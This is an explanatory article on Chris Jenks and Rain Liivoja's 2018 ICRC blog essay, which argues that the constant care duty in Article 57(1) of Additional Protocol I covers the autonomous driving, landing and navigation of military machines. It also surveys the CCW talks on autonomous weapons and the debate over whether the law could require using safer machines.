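# Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja on Machine Autonomy and the Duty of Constant Care

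## The constant care rule and the autonomous weapons debate before December 2018

Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja are legal scholars who study how the law of war applies to new military technology. Jenks is a law professor at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, and a 2024 Texas Tech University biography also lists him as the senior law of war adviser to the US Army's legal corps. Liivoja is a professor and deputy dean at the University of Queensland's law school. According to his university profile, his research focuses on military uses of artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

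On 11 December 2018, Jenks and Liivoja published a short essay, *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, on the Humanitarian Law and Policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Posts there carry their authors' views, not the ICRC's. Jenks and Liivoja asked whether the law protecting civilians in war governs what a military machine does by itself when it is not choosing or attacking a target, such as driving, landing or refuelling. Diplomats had mostly passed over this question. Jenks and Liivoja argued that the law does apply, based on one sentence in a 1977 treaty.

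### The text of Article 57

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. For wars between states, the main written rules protecting civilians during the fighting are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out its basic rule, distinction, under which the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

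Distinction does not stop civilians from dying in lawful attacks on military targets nearby, so AP I adds duties of precaution. Earlier treaties obliged attackers to warn civilians of a coming bombardment, but Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that before AP I lawyers had to derive any general duty of precaution from custom and from broad readings of the Hague and Geneva Conventions. Article 57 put the duties of the attacking side in one place. Article 57(1), the constant care duty, reads in full: "In the conduct of military operations, constant care shall be taken to spare the ..." The remaining paragraphs of Article 57 are more specific.

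| Paragraph | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "military operations" | Constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects |
| 2 | "attacks" | Verify the target; choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low; call off an attack if the target is not military or the expected civilian harm is excessive; warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it |
| 3 | A choice between targets of similar military value | Pick the one whose attack should endanger civilians least |
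| 4 | "military operations at sea or in the air" | All reasonable precautions against civilian losses |
| 5 | The whole article | No reading of it may authorise attacks on civilians |

Lawyers often summarise this, as Jenks and Liivoja do, by saying that paragraph 1 covers military operations and the rest covers attacks. Paragraph 4 does not quite fit the summary because it also uses the wider term "military operations", but the contrast that matters for their essay is between paragraphs 1 and 2, where the wording is plain.

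AP I defines only the narrower of the two terms, "attacks", which Article 49 describes as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a gun crew defending a town carries out an attack each time it fires, but trucking shells to the crew is not an attack.

To define "military operations", lawyers turn to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*. It defines the term broadly as any "movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". The last phrase excludes activities such as flood relief at home, but the definition does not specify how close the link to combat must be. The *Commentary* is not binding, but it has unusual standing for a scholarly work because most of its contributors had been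 at the 1974–1977 negotiations as members of the ICRC's delegation.

The same paragraph of the *Commentary* also helps the other side by describing the rest of Article 57 as "the practical application of this principle", which could mean that constant care requires only the listed precautions. The article's title, "Precautions in attack", supports the same reading. Quéguiner, writing as a legal adviser at the ICRC, knew both points and still concluded that paragraph 1 could create obligations of its own, because troop movements, deployments and retreats come under it and not under paragraph 2. He answers the objection from the title briefly, saying that paragraph 1 exists to connect the general duty of distinction with the practical precautions. That explains why drafters would open a narrow article with a broad sentence, but it does not show that they meant the sentence to impose separate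 obligations.

### Which states the duty binds

As a treaty, AP I binds only the states that have joined it, and most have. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The constant care duty binds the United States and other non-parties only to the extent that it is also customary law, meaning a practice that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes constant care in its Rule 15, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that runs a legal centre on IHL, relies on that rule as clear authority for the duty. AP I covers wars between states, but the ICRC's online casebook notes that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars.

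However, Rule 15 is weaker support for a wide reading than it appears. The study presents the ICRC's own findings about what states accept, and the US government publicly criticised its methods in 2007. The study also describes Rule 15 as a basic rule given further content by the six rules after it, all of which concern attacks. A state that is not party to AP I could accept Rule 15 in full and still deny that it applies to activities such as driving military trucks.

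### Cyber operations and Rule 114

Article 57(1) drew little notice for decades. It is abstract, and Quéguiner reports a common belief that it was merely "inspirational", or that it had legal force only when read together with one of the concrete rules below it. Lawyers also had little practical need for it. When armed forces killed civilians or wrecked their property, they usually did so in attacks, and paragraph 2 gave lawyers much more detailed rules for those.

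Cyber operations changed this, since many of them harm civilians without violence in the ordinary sense. For example, a state at war might freeze an enemy city's payment system for a week. Whether that counts as an attack matters because many of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply only to attacks, as explained in *Attack (international humanitarian law)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. By 2018 lawyers broadly agreed that a cyber operation counts as an attack if its effects are comparable to those of ordinary weapons. They did not agree on what law, if any, governed operations below that threshold, and a duty that applied to "military operations" was an obvious candidate.

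The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out how a group of experts convened by the same centre thought existing international law applies to cyber operations. Its Rule 114 requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects during hostilities that involve cyber operations. The rule refers to "hostilities" and applies whether or not a particular operation is an attack. The experts' commentary describes the duty as continuing: commanders and everyone else involved must stay alert to how their actions affect civilians and try to avoid unnecessary effects. The manual is not a treaty, and NATO has not adopted it as policy. It matters here because specialists had treated the neglected first paragraph of Article 57 as a working rule for a new technology. Jenks and Liivoja cite the cyber debate as the reason for the paragraph's new prominence.

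### The Geneva talks, 2013 to 2018

The debate over autonomous weapons, meanwhile, made little reference to constant care. It took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. In 2013 a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the CCW's member states agreed that year to take up the subject. They then held three informal meetings of experts. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, participants accepted after an early meeting that IHL applied to any new weapon but could not agree on whether it already made autonomous weapons illegal.

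Human Rights Watch (2016), a leading member of the campaign, argued for banning the weapons before they arrived, in a report timed for the CCW's review conference that December. The conference raised the level of the talks by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of state representatives. The group first met in November 2017.

The talks concentrated throughout on selecting and attacking targets, which the ICRC calls a weapon's "critical functions". The ICRC and the UN's disarmament research institute said "select and attack", while the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Human Rights Watch, among others, preferred "select and engage". Under either wording, an autonomous weapon system was one that, once activated, did both without further human intervention. A drone that took off, navigated and landed by itself but fired only on a remote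 operator's command fell outside the definition. This was a natural definition for a treaty about weapons, and it is also why participants in Geneva had little reason to consider Article 57(1).

The main legal dispute was over whether existing law was enough. The positions reported from the 2017 session by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, were often less opposed than the public argument suggested. France said it could not consider deploying such systems until someone had proved that they could comply with IHL. China said that systems that could not comply with IHL should be prohibited. Turkey thought IHL was a necessary basis but would not rule out studying whether it was sufficient. A state could hold any of these views and still see no need for a new treaty, since using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful. Supporters of a ban wanted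 more than existing law. Human Rights Watch rested part of its case on the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under principles of humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers them. It argued that complying with the clause required a ban on developing and producing the weapons as well as using them.

On 1 September 2018, after a week of meetings, the GGE agreed by consensus on ten "possible guiding principles". The first was that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. Others were that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons, that new weapons should undergo legal review, and that machines should not be described as if they were people. The principles created no new obligations and did not settle whether existing law was adequate. On 23 November, the CCW's member states approved another round of talks for 2019.

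### What Jenks and Liivoja had already argued

Both authors were already critical of how this debate was going when they wrote the essay. Jenks had opposed a ban from the start. When the UN expert Christof Heyns called in 2013 for a halt to work on lethal autonomous robots, Jenks replied, in SMU's *Skynet is already here*, "I am not advocating their use, but I object to an outright ban." According to the American Law Institute, he later spoke at a UN meeting similar to the GGE and then served on a delegation to the GGE.

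Jenks made his full case in a 2016 law review article, *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*. He accused the campaign of stirring up a moral panic about machines that did not exist while ignoring existing ones. Weapons able to select and engage targets without further human intervention had been in service since 1980, by his count in more than thirty countries, and the campaign could not say which of them its ban would cover. Jenks thought this was why the CCW talks had stalled, writing that "the international community cannot even agree about what they disagree about".

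He proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people, which would still allow the systems that armed forces use against incoming missiles and other objects. This answers the complaint about existing weapons, most of which are defensive and aimed at materiel. The moratorium would have been harder to apply to a system built for use against both vehicles and their crews, because someone would have to decide which purpose was primary.

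Liivoja (2018), in *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots*, published in September 2018, days after the GGE session ended, started from the same existing weapons. Since the 1970s navies have fitted ships with guns such as the Phalanx, which automatically shoot down incoming missiles once switched on, and these had caused no great controversy. Supporters of a ban argued that the negotiators of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions had also begun without a precise definition. Liivoja thought the comparison failed because those negotiators knew what kind of test they needed, and they settled on technical features such as the number and weight of the bomblets. With autonomy, states did not know where to draw the line or what to measure.

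Austria, Brazil and Chile had suggested avoiding the problem by negotiating over the degree of control that humans must keep, instead of over the weapon. Liivoja doubted that this removed the difficulty. If control means that a person approves each target in real time, the Phalanx would fail the test. If it means being able to call a weapon back until the moment of impact, a bullet or a thrown rock would also fail. A looser standard would count design, testing and programming as forms of control, but some governments would find that a poor substitute for a human decision at the critical moment. Liivoja therefore said that the "furious agreement" on keeping humans involved "hides a deep disagreement about what that means".

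Liivoja traced part of that disagreement to a difference over what the law of war is for. The United States argued that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Costa Rica and Cuba objected to any mention of benefits. Some governments judge a weapon by its results, while others hold that certain weapons need restricting whatever their results. A more precise definition of autonomy would not resolve that difference.

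## The 2018 argument that constant care covers every autonomous function

The lack of a precise definition of autonomy had caused frustration and confusion at the Geneva talks. In their essay for the ICRC blog, Jenks and Liivoja defined machine autonomy broadly, as a machine's capacity to carry out a task "without the need for real-time input or direction from a human operator". Under this definition, the machine's complexity does not matter. Software that picks a route through a city and an autopilot that only holds a course both qualify, although an engineer might call the autopilot automatic rather than autonomous.

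Jenks and Liivoja gave two reasons for this breadth. First, the division of work between people and machine changes during a mission, so a single label for the whole system soon stops fitting. Second, complexity is only one of several scales along which autonomy varies, and sorting systems by complexity alone has little practical use. Their example is a drone that takes off, navigates and refuels by itself while a remote operator controls its weapon. It falls outside the Geneva definition, but a lawyer can still ask which rules govern each of those autonomous functions.

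This definition is wide enough to include much ordinary equipment. That does not weaken the argument, because Article 57(1) does not mention autonomy and applies to a truck whether a soldier drives it or it steers itself. The definition only identifies the functions that the Geneva talks had left aside.

### How the essay reads Article 57(1)

Jenks and Liivoja begin their legal argument with the word "shall", which they say makes paragraph 1 binding on the parties to AP I, however general it is. They are right, but this does little to support their argument, because a lawyer who thinks the paragraph operates only through the specific precautions listed below it can also agree that it is binding.

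Their argument depends mostly on their next claim, that paragraph 1 has legal effect independently of the rest of Article 57 and a wider scope. They rely on the contrast between "military operations" and "attacks", and on the ICRC *Commentary*'s broad definition of the first term. They explain that constant care would cover only a machine's critical functions if it applied only to attacks, but also covers navigation, landing and refuelling if it applies to military operations in general. It then covers unarmed machines too, since an army can conduct an operation with vehicles that carry no weapons.

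Jenks and Liivoja turn to a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, for the content of the duty. The group met between 2012 and 2016 to examine how the law on the conduct of hostilities applies to modern warfare. Its members agreed that constant care covers all military operations, despite Article 57's title. They thought the wording was clear, and that limiting the paragraph to attacks would make it largely redundant, because paragraphs 2 to 5 already cover attacks. They also cited the British military manual, under which "military operations" includes moving and deploying forces.

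Jenks and Liivoja quote the group's description of constant care as "a positive and continuous obligation aimed at risk mitigation and harm prevention". It is an obligation of conduct, which a party fulfils by exercising due diligence. A doctor similarly owes a patient competent treatment but does not promise a cure. The amount of care required varies with the danger. The group said the rules on attacks are detailed because attacks usually pose the greatest risk to civilians.

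The study group's report gives the essay respectable support, but it is not independent of the essay's other authorities, because the group relied on Quéguiner and the *Commentary*. The group took its remark that the duty applies at "all levels of operations", which the essay repeats, from a 2015 article by Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor who had helped draft the group's chapter on precautions. The British manual was the only state document the group cited for the wide reading. In treaty interpretation, state practice counts for more than agreement among scholars, and there is little state practice on this point.

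### Driverless trucks and broken radio links

Jenks and Liivoja apply the rule to driverless supply vehicles, using a British and American project called Coalition Assured Autonomous Resupply. The project's first demonstration was a week-long exercise in Michigan in 2017, according to the UK government's *US and UK Armies lead the way in world-first for robotic vehicles*. A British six-tonne truck led two American trucks at up to 25 miles per hour. The vehicles followed GPS waypoints or real-time information while safety drivers monitored them. The vehicles controlled their own speed and steering, according to the UK government's *Xbox controllers, Hoverbikes and robotic trucks trialled by British and American Armies*. Soldiers also drove a 4x4 remotely with an adapted games controller. The 4x4's driving was not autonomous by the essay's definition, because a person directed it throughout.

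A British defence scientist said the technology could one day reduce "the burden on and risk to the military user". Resupplying troops near the front is dangerous, and driverless vehicles would save some drivers' lives. Jenks and Liivoja quote the remark, but their concern extends to civilians. They argue that, since armies increasingly fight in and around towns, Article 57(1) requires armed forces to consider civilian safety when they design and rely on such vehicles. A driverless truck should avoid hitting people and damaging buildings or infrastructure.

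The project's later history shows the advantage of asking about functions. The U.S. Army reported that a demonstration in August 2019 included a small supply vehicle carrying a remotely operated, non-lethal weapon station for its own defence. Adding the weapon may bring the vehicle within talks about weapons, but it does not change how the vehicle drives, so on the essay's reading the duty of care in driving stays the same.

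The essay's other example is an uncrewed aircraft, which should be able to stay clear of civilian air traffic and should not crash into civilian objects when it loses the link to its operator. Jenks and Liivoja cover this example in one sentence and do not say who has to do what. They do not propose the following division of the work, which extends their argument.

Suppose an army flies ammunition by drone to a forward post. The direct route crosses a town, and the enemy often jams radio signals.

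- The designer has to decide what the aircraft does when the link drops. It might circle while trying to reconnect, then fly to a landing place chosen in advance. The designer should test this under jamming, including jamming that also blocks satellite navigation, and tell the users where it fails.
- The commander has to decide whether to fly and by what route. If going round the town costs ten minutes, care probably requires the detour. If the post is about to run out of ammunition under attack, the commander can accept more risk. After losing two aircraft over the town in a week, the commander has to think again, because the duty is a continuing one.
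- The operator has to load the right emergency plan for that day's route and check that the landing place is still empty, since displaced families may have camped there overnight. During the flight the operator watches the signal and turns back if it weakens.

Once the link is lost, the operator can do nothing. A human driver can brake at the last moment, but with an autonomous machine, people have to take nearly all the care before anything goes wrong.

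If the drone then falls on a house, the crash alone does not prove a breach. Due diligence concerns what the army could reasonably have foreseen and done beforehand. A hidden fault in a properly tested motor would not put the army in breach. Its conduct would be much harder to defend if its engineers had warned that the drone drifted under jamming and the commander had sent it over the town to save ten minutes. That decision would be just as careless if the drone had crashed in an empty field.

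According to Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states and legal experts appear to agree that an unintended incident with an autonomous weapon is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction and the party took enough care. They have not settled how much care is enough. Outsiders can see the wreckage, but the army usually holds the test records and route plans that would show whether it took care.

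### Wording, title and the principle of distinction

The change of wording is still the best evidence for the essay's reading. The drafters had a defined, narrower term, "attacks", and used it in the next paragraph. Diamond and van Benthem (2026), in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, defend the same reading. They too point to the word "shall". They also argue that interpreters should give every treaty provision some effect of its own, and that a duty limited to attacks would leave civilians unprotected against the other dangers of military operations.

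Their second ground is weaker than it looks, because paragraph 1 could have its own effect even if it applied only to attacks. It could require precautions that paragraph 2 does not list, or guide the interpretation of vague words there, such as "feasible". The third ground assumes that the drafters wanted to close the gap, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

The drafting history is another reason not to rely too heavily on a single change of term. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, accepts the wide reading, writing about constant care in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a series from the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US Military Academy. But Lubin notes that the *Commentary* calls the wording of Article 57 the "fruit of laborious compromise". Negotiators who bargained that hard may have chosen each word deliberately, or they may have combined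 phrases from different proposals without making them consistent.

The article's title, "Precautions in attack", and its place among the rules on targeting count against reading paragraph 1 to cover more than attacks. Paragraph 4 offers an answer that Jenks and Liivoja did not use. Like paragraph 1, it refers to "military operations", so the article contains, under the same title, a separate duty that is wider than attacks. As worded, that duty would also directly cover their example of the aircraft with the broken link, whatever paragraph 1 means. It applies only at sea and in the air, so it does not cover trucks.

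A reader objected in a comment under the ICRC post that constant care may only put the principle of distinction into practice when a party plans attacks, as the rule's title and context suggest. On that reading, it creates no broader duty that would cover, for example, autonomous transport. Distinction concerns the people and objects a party directs its operations against. If the commenter is right, the rule does not cover an accident in which a supply truck runs over a pedestrian, because the truck was not directed against anyone.

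Quéguiner, whom the essay cites as an authority, gives this objection some support. He calls constant care "a direct consequence of the fundamental rule of distinction", though he also thinks the paragraph can create obligations of its own. But a rule derived from distinction can still cover unintended harm. Article 57 already goes further than forbidding attacks on civilians, since paragraph 2 also requires attackers to limit the harm they do to civilians by accident. The commenter's other point, that the context is one of attacks, is harder to answer. The text better supports the wide reading, but a state could reject it in good faith.

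### Transport "with a view to combat"

Even on the wide reading, constant care does not cover everything an army does. The *Commentary* includes only activities carried out "with a view to combat", and Jenks and Liivoja say only that Article 57(1) "would have some application" to supply vehicles. They do not discuss how closely an activity must be connected to fighting.

Carrying ammunition to troops at the front is clearly a military operation. Diamond and van Benthem include preparations for fighting, such as building fortifications, and even orders for civilians to leave an area before an operation. If digging a trench counts, so should bringing fuel and food to the soldiers who will fight from it. But a driverless van carrying office furniture between two barracks far from the war has no real connection with combat.

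It is hard to find a natural stopping point between the two. In the Lieber Institute post, Lubin proposes a "proximity test" based on how closely an activity is related to combat objectives, and admits that applying it is subjective. He devised it for gathering and processing data, but supply chains raise the same difficulty. A crate of shells may travel from a factory to a port, then to a large depot and finally to a gun. The British and American project deliberately joined the long-distance convoy to the final delivery. A lawyer could treat the whole journey as one operation, or hold that the duty begins only when the convoy enters the area of fighting.

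The uncertainty probably matters least on the early legs, on a state's own roads far from the fighting, where its traffic and safety laws may protect pedestrians whether or not Article 57(1) applies. It matters more on foreign territory near the front, where local authorities may be unable to enforce such laws, and the connection with combat is also clearest there. So the essay's conclusion is best stated as covering every autonomous function that armed forces use in a military operation, rather than every one they own.

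### Designers working in peacetime

The essay's requirement that forces design vehicles with civilians in mind is harder to find in the text of Article 57(1), which begins "In the conduct of military operations". Engineers may finish a navigation system years before a war, and writing software in peacetime is not conducting a military operation.

In the Lieber Institute post, Lubin argues that "constant" means without any limit in time, so the duty applies in peace as well as war and should shape the design of military AI. Diamond and van Benthem more cautiously apply the duty from the training of troops to the assessments made after an operation, and add that it "arguably" covers peacetime preparations. But the sentence's opening words tie the duty to military operations, so "constant" more naturally means throughout those operations.

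Article 36 of AP I, on legal review, supports the same conclusion. It expressly covers the study, development and acquisition of new weapons, which shows that the drafters used explicit language when they wanted to bind states at the design stage. However, Article 36 applies only to weapons and to means and methods of warfare, and an unarmed supply truck may be none of these. If Article 57(1) does not apply to the truck's designers either, no rule in AP I clearly requires them to consider civilians.

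Even for weapons, lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply to design. Bruun and colleagues report on a meeting of 27 legal experts that SIPRI held in Stockholm in November 2022. The experts generally accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions in attack does not, on its face, concern development. Some still thought it relevant to design, particularly in light of constant care, and argued that a state must build its weapons so that users can cancel an attack. Others thought a built-in fail-safe was one feature for a commander to weigh when choosing a weapon, and that using a weapon without one could therefore be lawful in some circumstances.

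A less ambitious argument would achieve most of what Jenks and Liivoja want. The treaty binds the state, and the state that commissions the machine is usually the one that deploys it. If the state flies a drone over a town and the drone has no safe response to a lost link, the state fails to take care during the operation, even though the omission dates from years earlier. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the operator had no way to intervene, because it could have chosen another route or vehicle. Designers then have a strong reason to build the safeguard, although the treaty does not address them. On this reading, however, the state does not breach Article 57(1) while the faulty drone sits in a warehouse.

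### Constant care and harm that builds up

Recent writers mostly accept the duty's wide scope and put it to new uses. Lubin wants it to protect civilians' personal data. Corn and Smotherman, in *Improving Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in an Era of Maneuver War* (2025), argue that armies should build junior leaders' legal training around military necessity and constant care. But Michael Schmitt, who also helped draft the study group's chapter on precautions, later called it an open question whether Article 57(1) restates customary law. In the Lieber Institute post, Lubin quotes him as adding that, even if the duty covers all military operations, "there is uncertainty about its precise meaning in concrete situations". Lubin thinks the duty is definitely custom. Their disagreement affects the trucks in Michigan because the United Kingdom is a party to AP I and the United States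 is not.

Diamond and van Benthem do the most to explain what the duty requires in practice. They write about cumulative mental harm, such as depression or post-traumatic stress that builds up as a family lives through repeated attacks, flight and hunger. Lawyers usually judge attacks one at a time, and no single event may look serious enough to count. Constant care suits the problem better because it applies to an operation as a whole, and the duty to "spare" civilians is not limited to physical injury. They conclude that a party must first set up the training, guidelines and procedures it needs to assess such harm, and then use them in each operation. A party with no meaningful system of this kind could not claim to be taking constant care, whatever happened on a particular day.

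The twofold duty applies easily to machines, though their article is not about autonomy. An army that flies supply drones would need to take care on each flight and have a standing procedure for reviewing near misses and lost links. The point about accumulation also applies. One drone passing low over a village at night is a nuisance, but a machine that needs no rest can do it every hour for months. A commander who approves each flight separately may never consider the cumulative effect on the villagers.

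Diamond and van Benthem acknowledge their argument's main weakness, which is that the duty requires only what is reasonable in the circumstances. This leaves the parties wide discretion, which they could use to avoid doing much. Diamond and van Benthem reply by citing a 2000 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that Articles 57 and 58 should be read to expand the protection of civilians. But the tribunal was narrowing what it called "the discretionary power to attack", which a supply flight does not involve.

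## The 2018 suggestion that the law might require autonomy

If constant care covers how an army drives its trucks, it may also cover the choice of who or what drives them. Jenks and Liivoja raise this possibility near the end of their essay on the ICRC blog, where they imagine autonomous vehicles that have become less likely than remotely piloted ones to crash into civilians and their property. "Arguably", they write, Article 57(1) would at some point require "States that have such vehicles to use them".

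Taking care includes choosing the machine carefully as well as operating it well, because both affect the danger to other people. An army that sends its more dangerous trucks through a village while safer ones sit in the depot has to explain why. By the same reasoning, the law might require a state to hand a task to a machine, whereas most of the legal debate about military autonomy concerned what the law might forbid. Jenks and Liivoja do not claim that autonomous vehicles safer than human-driven ones existed in 2018, or say how much safer they would have to be.

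### Using, buying and developing safer machines

Jenks and Liivoja suggest only a duty to use safer machines, which is different from a duty to buy or develop them. If an army owns driverless trucks with a better safety record than its other vehicles, a duty to use them would forbid it from leaving them idle without good reason. A duty to buy would oblige an army with no such trucks to order some, and a duty to develop would oblige a state to fund research into a truck that nobody yet makes. Jenks and Liivoja describe whether states must "develop, acquire or utilize" new technology to comply with IHL as a broader question, and leave it open.

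The wording of Article 57(1) gives them good reason to stop there, since neither designing a vehicle nor signing a purchase contract in peacetime is conducting a military operation. A state can also meet Article 36's requirement for a legal review without asking whether a safer weapon is on the market.

The reader who commented under the essay thought that states would more readily accept a duty limited to their "existing assets". States would have to use whatever equipment they owned that spared civilians, but could keep using less capable equipment if they had nothing better. The reader was predicting what governments would accept, not interpreting the text. The prediction is plausible, since a duty to buy better equipment would open every defence budget to legal challenge.

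### The dispute over precision-guided weapons

The commenter pointed out that lawyers had already debated a similar question about precision weapons. Markham and Schmitt (2013) report in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* that attackers used precision munitions in 8.8 percent of air strikes in the 1991 Gulf War and in 68 percent during the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. As these weapons became common, some writers argued that forces that owned them had to use them, at least in cities. Markham and Schmitt cite a 1992 article by Danielle Infeld and a 2000 article by Stuart Belt as examples.

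Markham and Schmitt reject any such blanket rule, but they accept that the law may require a precision weapon when one is available, its use is feasible and it would reduce civilian harm. However, no state has to acquire precision weapons, because under the law of war the battlefield is "come as you are". A commander who is short of guided bombs may also lawfully use unguided ones today if saving the guided ones for a coming battle in a city would spare more civilians.

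Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to a duty. Gross (2015), in *The New Way of War*, concedes that no treaty or customary rule obliges states to use armed drones, but argues that lawyers could derive such a duty from the basic principles of the law of war if drones do reduce civilian deaths. In a guest post for Just Security, Gross asks how far the duty would extend and finds several difficulties:

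- An army might have to use up all its accurate weapons before it could fire anything else.
- States might invest less in accurate weapons to avoid having to use them.
- Rich states would fight under stricter rules than poor ones, although the law of war is supposed to bind all parties equally.

He recommends working case by case instead of trying to define the duty in advance.

These difficulties are less serious for supply trucks. A truck, unlike a bomb, can be used again, so using the safest ones first does not exhaust the supply. An army with only ten of them would still have to decide where they would do the most good. Armies also want driverless trucks to protect their own soldiers, and few would give up that benefit to escape a legal duty. The objection about equality is weak even for weapons, since the duty to take feasible precautions already requires more of more capable armies.

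In another respect, though, trucks are the harder case, because Article 57(1), unlike Article 57(2), does not mention the choice of equipment. If Article 57(2) creates only a qualified duty to use precision weapons, the more general Article 57(1) can hardly create an absolute duty to use driverless trucks. The essay's phrase "States that have such vehicles" should therefore mean states that have them available for the operation, in working order and with trained people to run them.

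### An invented example with supply trucks

In this invented example, an army's remotely driven supply trucks have 4 collisions with civilians per 100,000 km, and its autonomous ones have 1. Over 500,000 km, the army should expect 20 collisions if it uses the remotely driven trucks and 5 if it uses the autonomous ones. If both kinds are available and deliver supplies equally well, it is hard to see how an army taking constant care could choose the remotely driven trucks.

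Now suppose that those rates hold only on open roads. In crowded towns, where children run out between parked cars, the remotely driven trucks still have 4 collisions per 100,000 km but the autonomous ones have 6, so the remotely driven trucks are safer there. If the army drives 400,000 km on open roads and 100,000 km in towns, the expected collisions are as follows.

| Trucks used | Open roads | Towns | Total |
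|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven everywhere | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Autonomous everywhere | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Autonomous on open roads, remotely driven in towns | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Switching entirely to autonomous trucks would halve the total number of collisions but would still cause two more than the mixed plan. The army could not excuse those two by pointing to its improved average. Any duty would therefore apply to the choice of truck for a particular journey, and the right choice could change from day to day. If the enemy began jamming radio signals in the town, the remotely driven truck might become the more dangerous one there as well.

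The comparison also counts a scraped wall and a dead pedestrian as one collision each, although an army taking care would treat them very differently. It leaves out other options as well. A truck driven by a soldier might be the safest for civilians, but it would expose the soldier to attack, and a commander may take that risk into account. Delivering at night, when the streets are empty, might prevent more collisions than either technology.

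### Measuring collision rates in wartime

An army would rarely have figures as clear as these. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. Wood therefore thinks people should ask how reliable a system is for a particular task, place and user. Likewise, a truck's record on a test track in Michigan is weak evidence of how it will behave in a bombed city.

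War also adds dangers that peacetime tests miss. The ICRC's 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists hacking, false signals, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The paper is about weapons, but an enemy can also feed false position signals to an autonomous supply truck.

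Even honestly kept records may contain too few collisions to settle the matter. In the invented example, if collisions happen independently, each kind of truck would have to drive about a million kilometres in towns before the expected gap, 40 collisions against 60, was twice the variation that chance would normally produce. A software update or a change in enemy tactics could make the figures obsolete long before then. The larger gap on open roads would reach the same level after about 220,000 km. The comparison could also mislead if commanders sent autonomous trucks mainly on quiet routes, or if nobody reported collisions on roads under fire.

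However, the law does not require certainty. For precautions in attack, both the ICRC and Markham and Schmitt expect commanders to act on the information reasonably available at the time, and a general duty of due diligence could hardly require more. A commander who ignored the open-road record would have little defence, but one choosing a truck for the town after a few months of mixed results could reasonably choose either. The suggested duty would therefore constrain the choice mainly where one machine was clearly safer, but an army could not easily claim to have been careful if it had kept no records.

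### Whether a weapons protocol could conflict with AP I

Jenks and Liivoja argue that the law covers autonomous navigation, but they do not want the CCW talks to take it up. They find it hard to see how a function that is not part of a weapon could come under a treaty about particular weapons. They also warn against treating such functions and weapons as completely separate subjects. A future CCW protocol might forbid some autonomous functions while AP I obliged states to use others, which could put a treaty "regulating autonomy" in tension with one "arguably requiring autonomy".

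As they describe it, this would not be a legal conflict, because the two rules would cover different functions and a state could always obey both. Suppose a protocol bans drones that choose and attack people without human intervention, while AP I requires an army to use an automatic landing system because it crashes less often than remote pilots do. The army can let the drone land itself and leave the decision to fire to a person.

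A protocol that restricted autonomy in general could cause real problems. It might require a person to control every movement of an armed vehicle in real time. An army would then have to control its armed supply trucks this way even if they drove more safely by themselves. Jenks and Liivoja have some reason to worry about loose drafting, because they see autonomy as a "general technology descriptor" that could apply to almost any future weapon system.

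The ICRC's proposed limits would avoid this problem. Its definition of autonomous weapons, like the one used in Geneva, leaves out autonomy in navigation, and it wants any new limits to supplement existing IHL, not replace it. Some of the limits would restrict how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate. A vehicle could still drive itself beyond that area if its crew or remote operator had switched off its ability to choose targets.

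### Human judgement in attacks

A sharper conflict could arise if existing law required autonomy in targeting as well. Jenks and Liivoja do not argue that it does, but someone could extend their reasoning to targeting. If the duty of constant care may require using an autonomous vehicle when it is safer than a human driver, someone could argue that the duty to choose less harmful means of attack requires using an autonomous weapon when it would cause less harm.

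The United States has defended the factual half of this argument. Speaking as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, Paul Ney (2019) said in *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference* that autonomy had improved people's control over the use of force. His example was a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which no human gunner could do by hand. Ney saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually and thought human control was useful only as a means of complying with the law. He warned states not to stigmatise technology that might improve compliance.

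This is still far from a duty to use autonomy. Ney opposed restrictions on explosive weapons in populated areas because he wanted commanders to have more options, and an obligation to use autonomous systems would give them fewer. He was also wary of new rules introduced through "novel legal interpretations", which is how a US official might describe the essay's suggestion.

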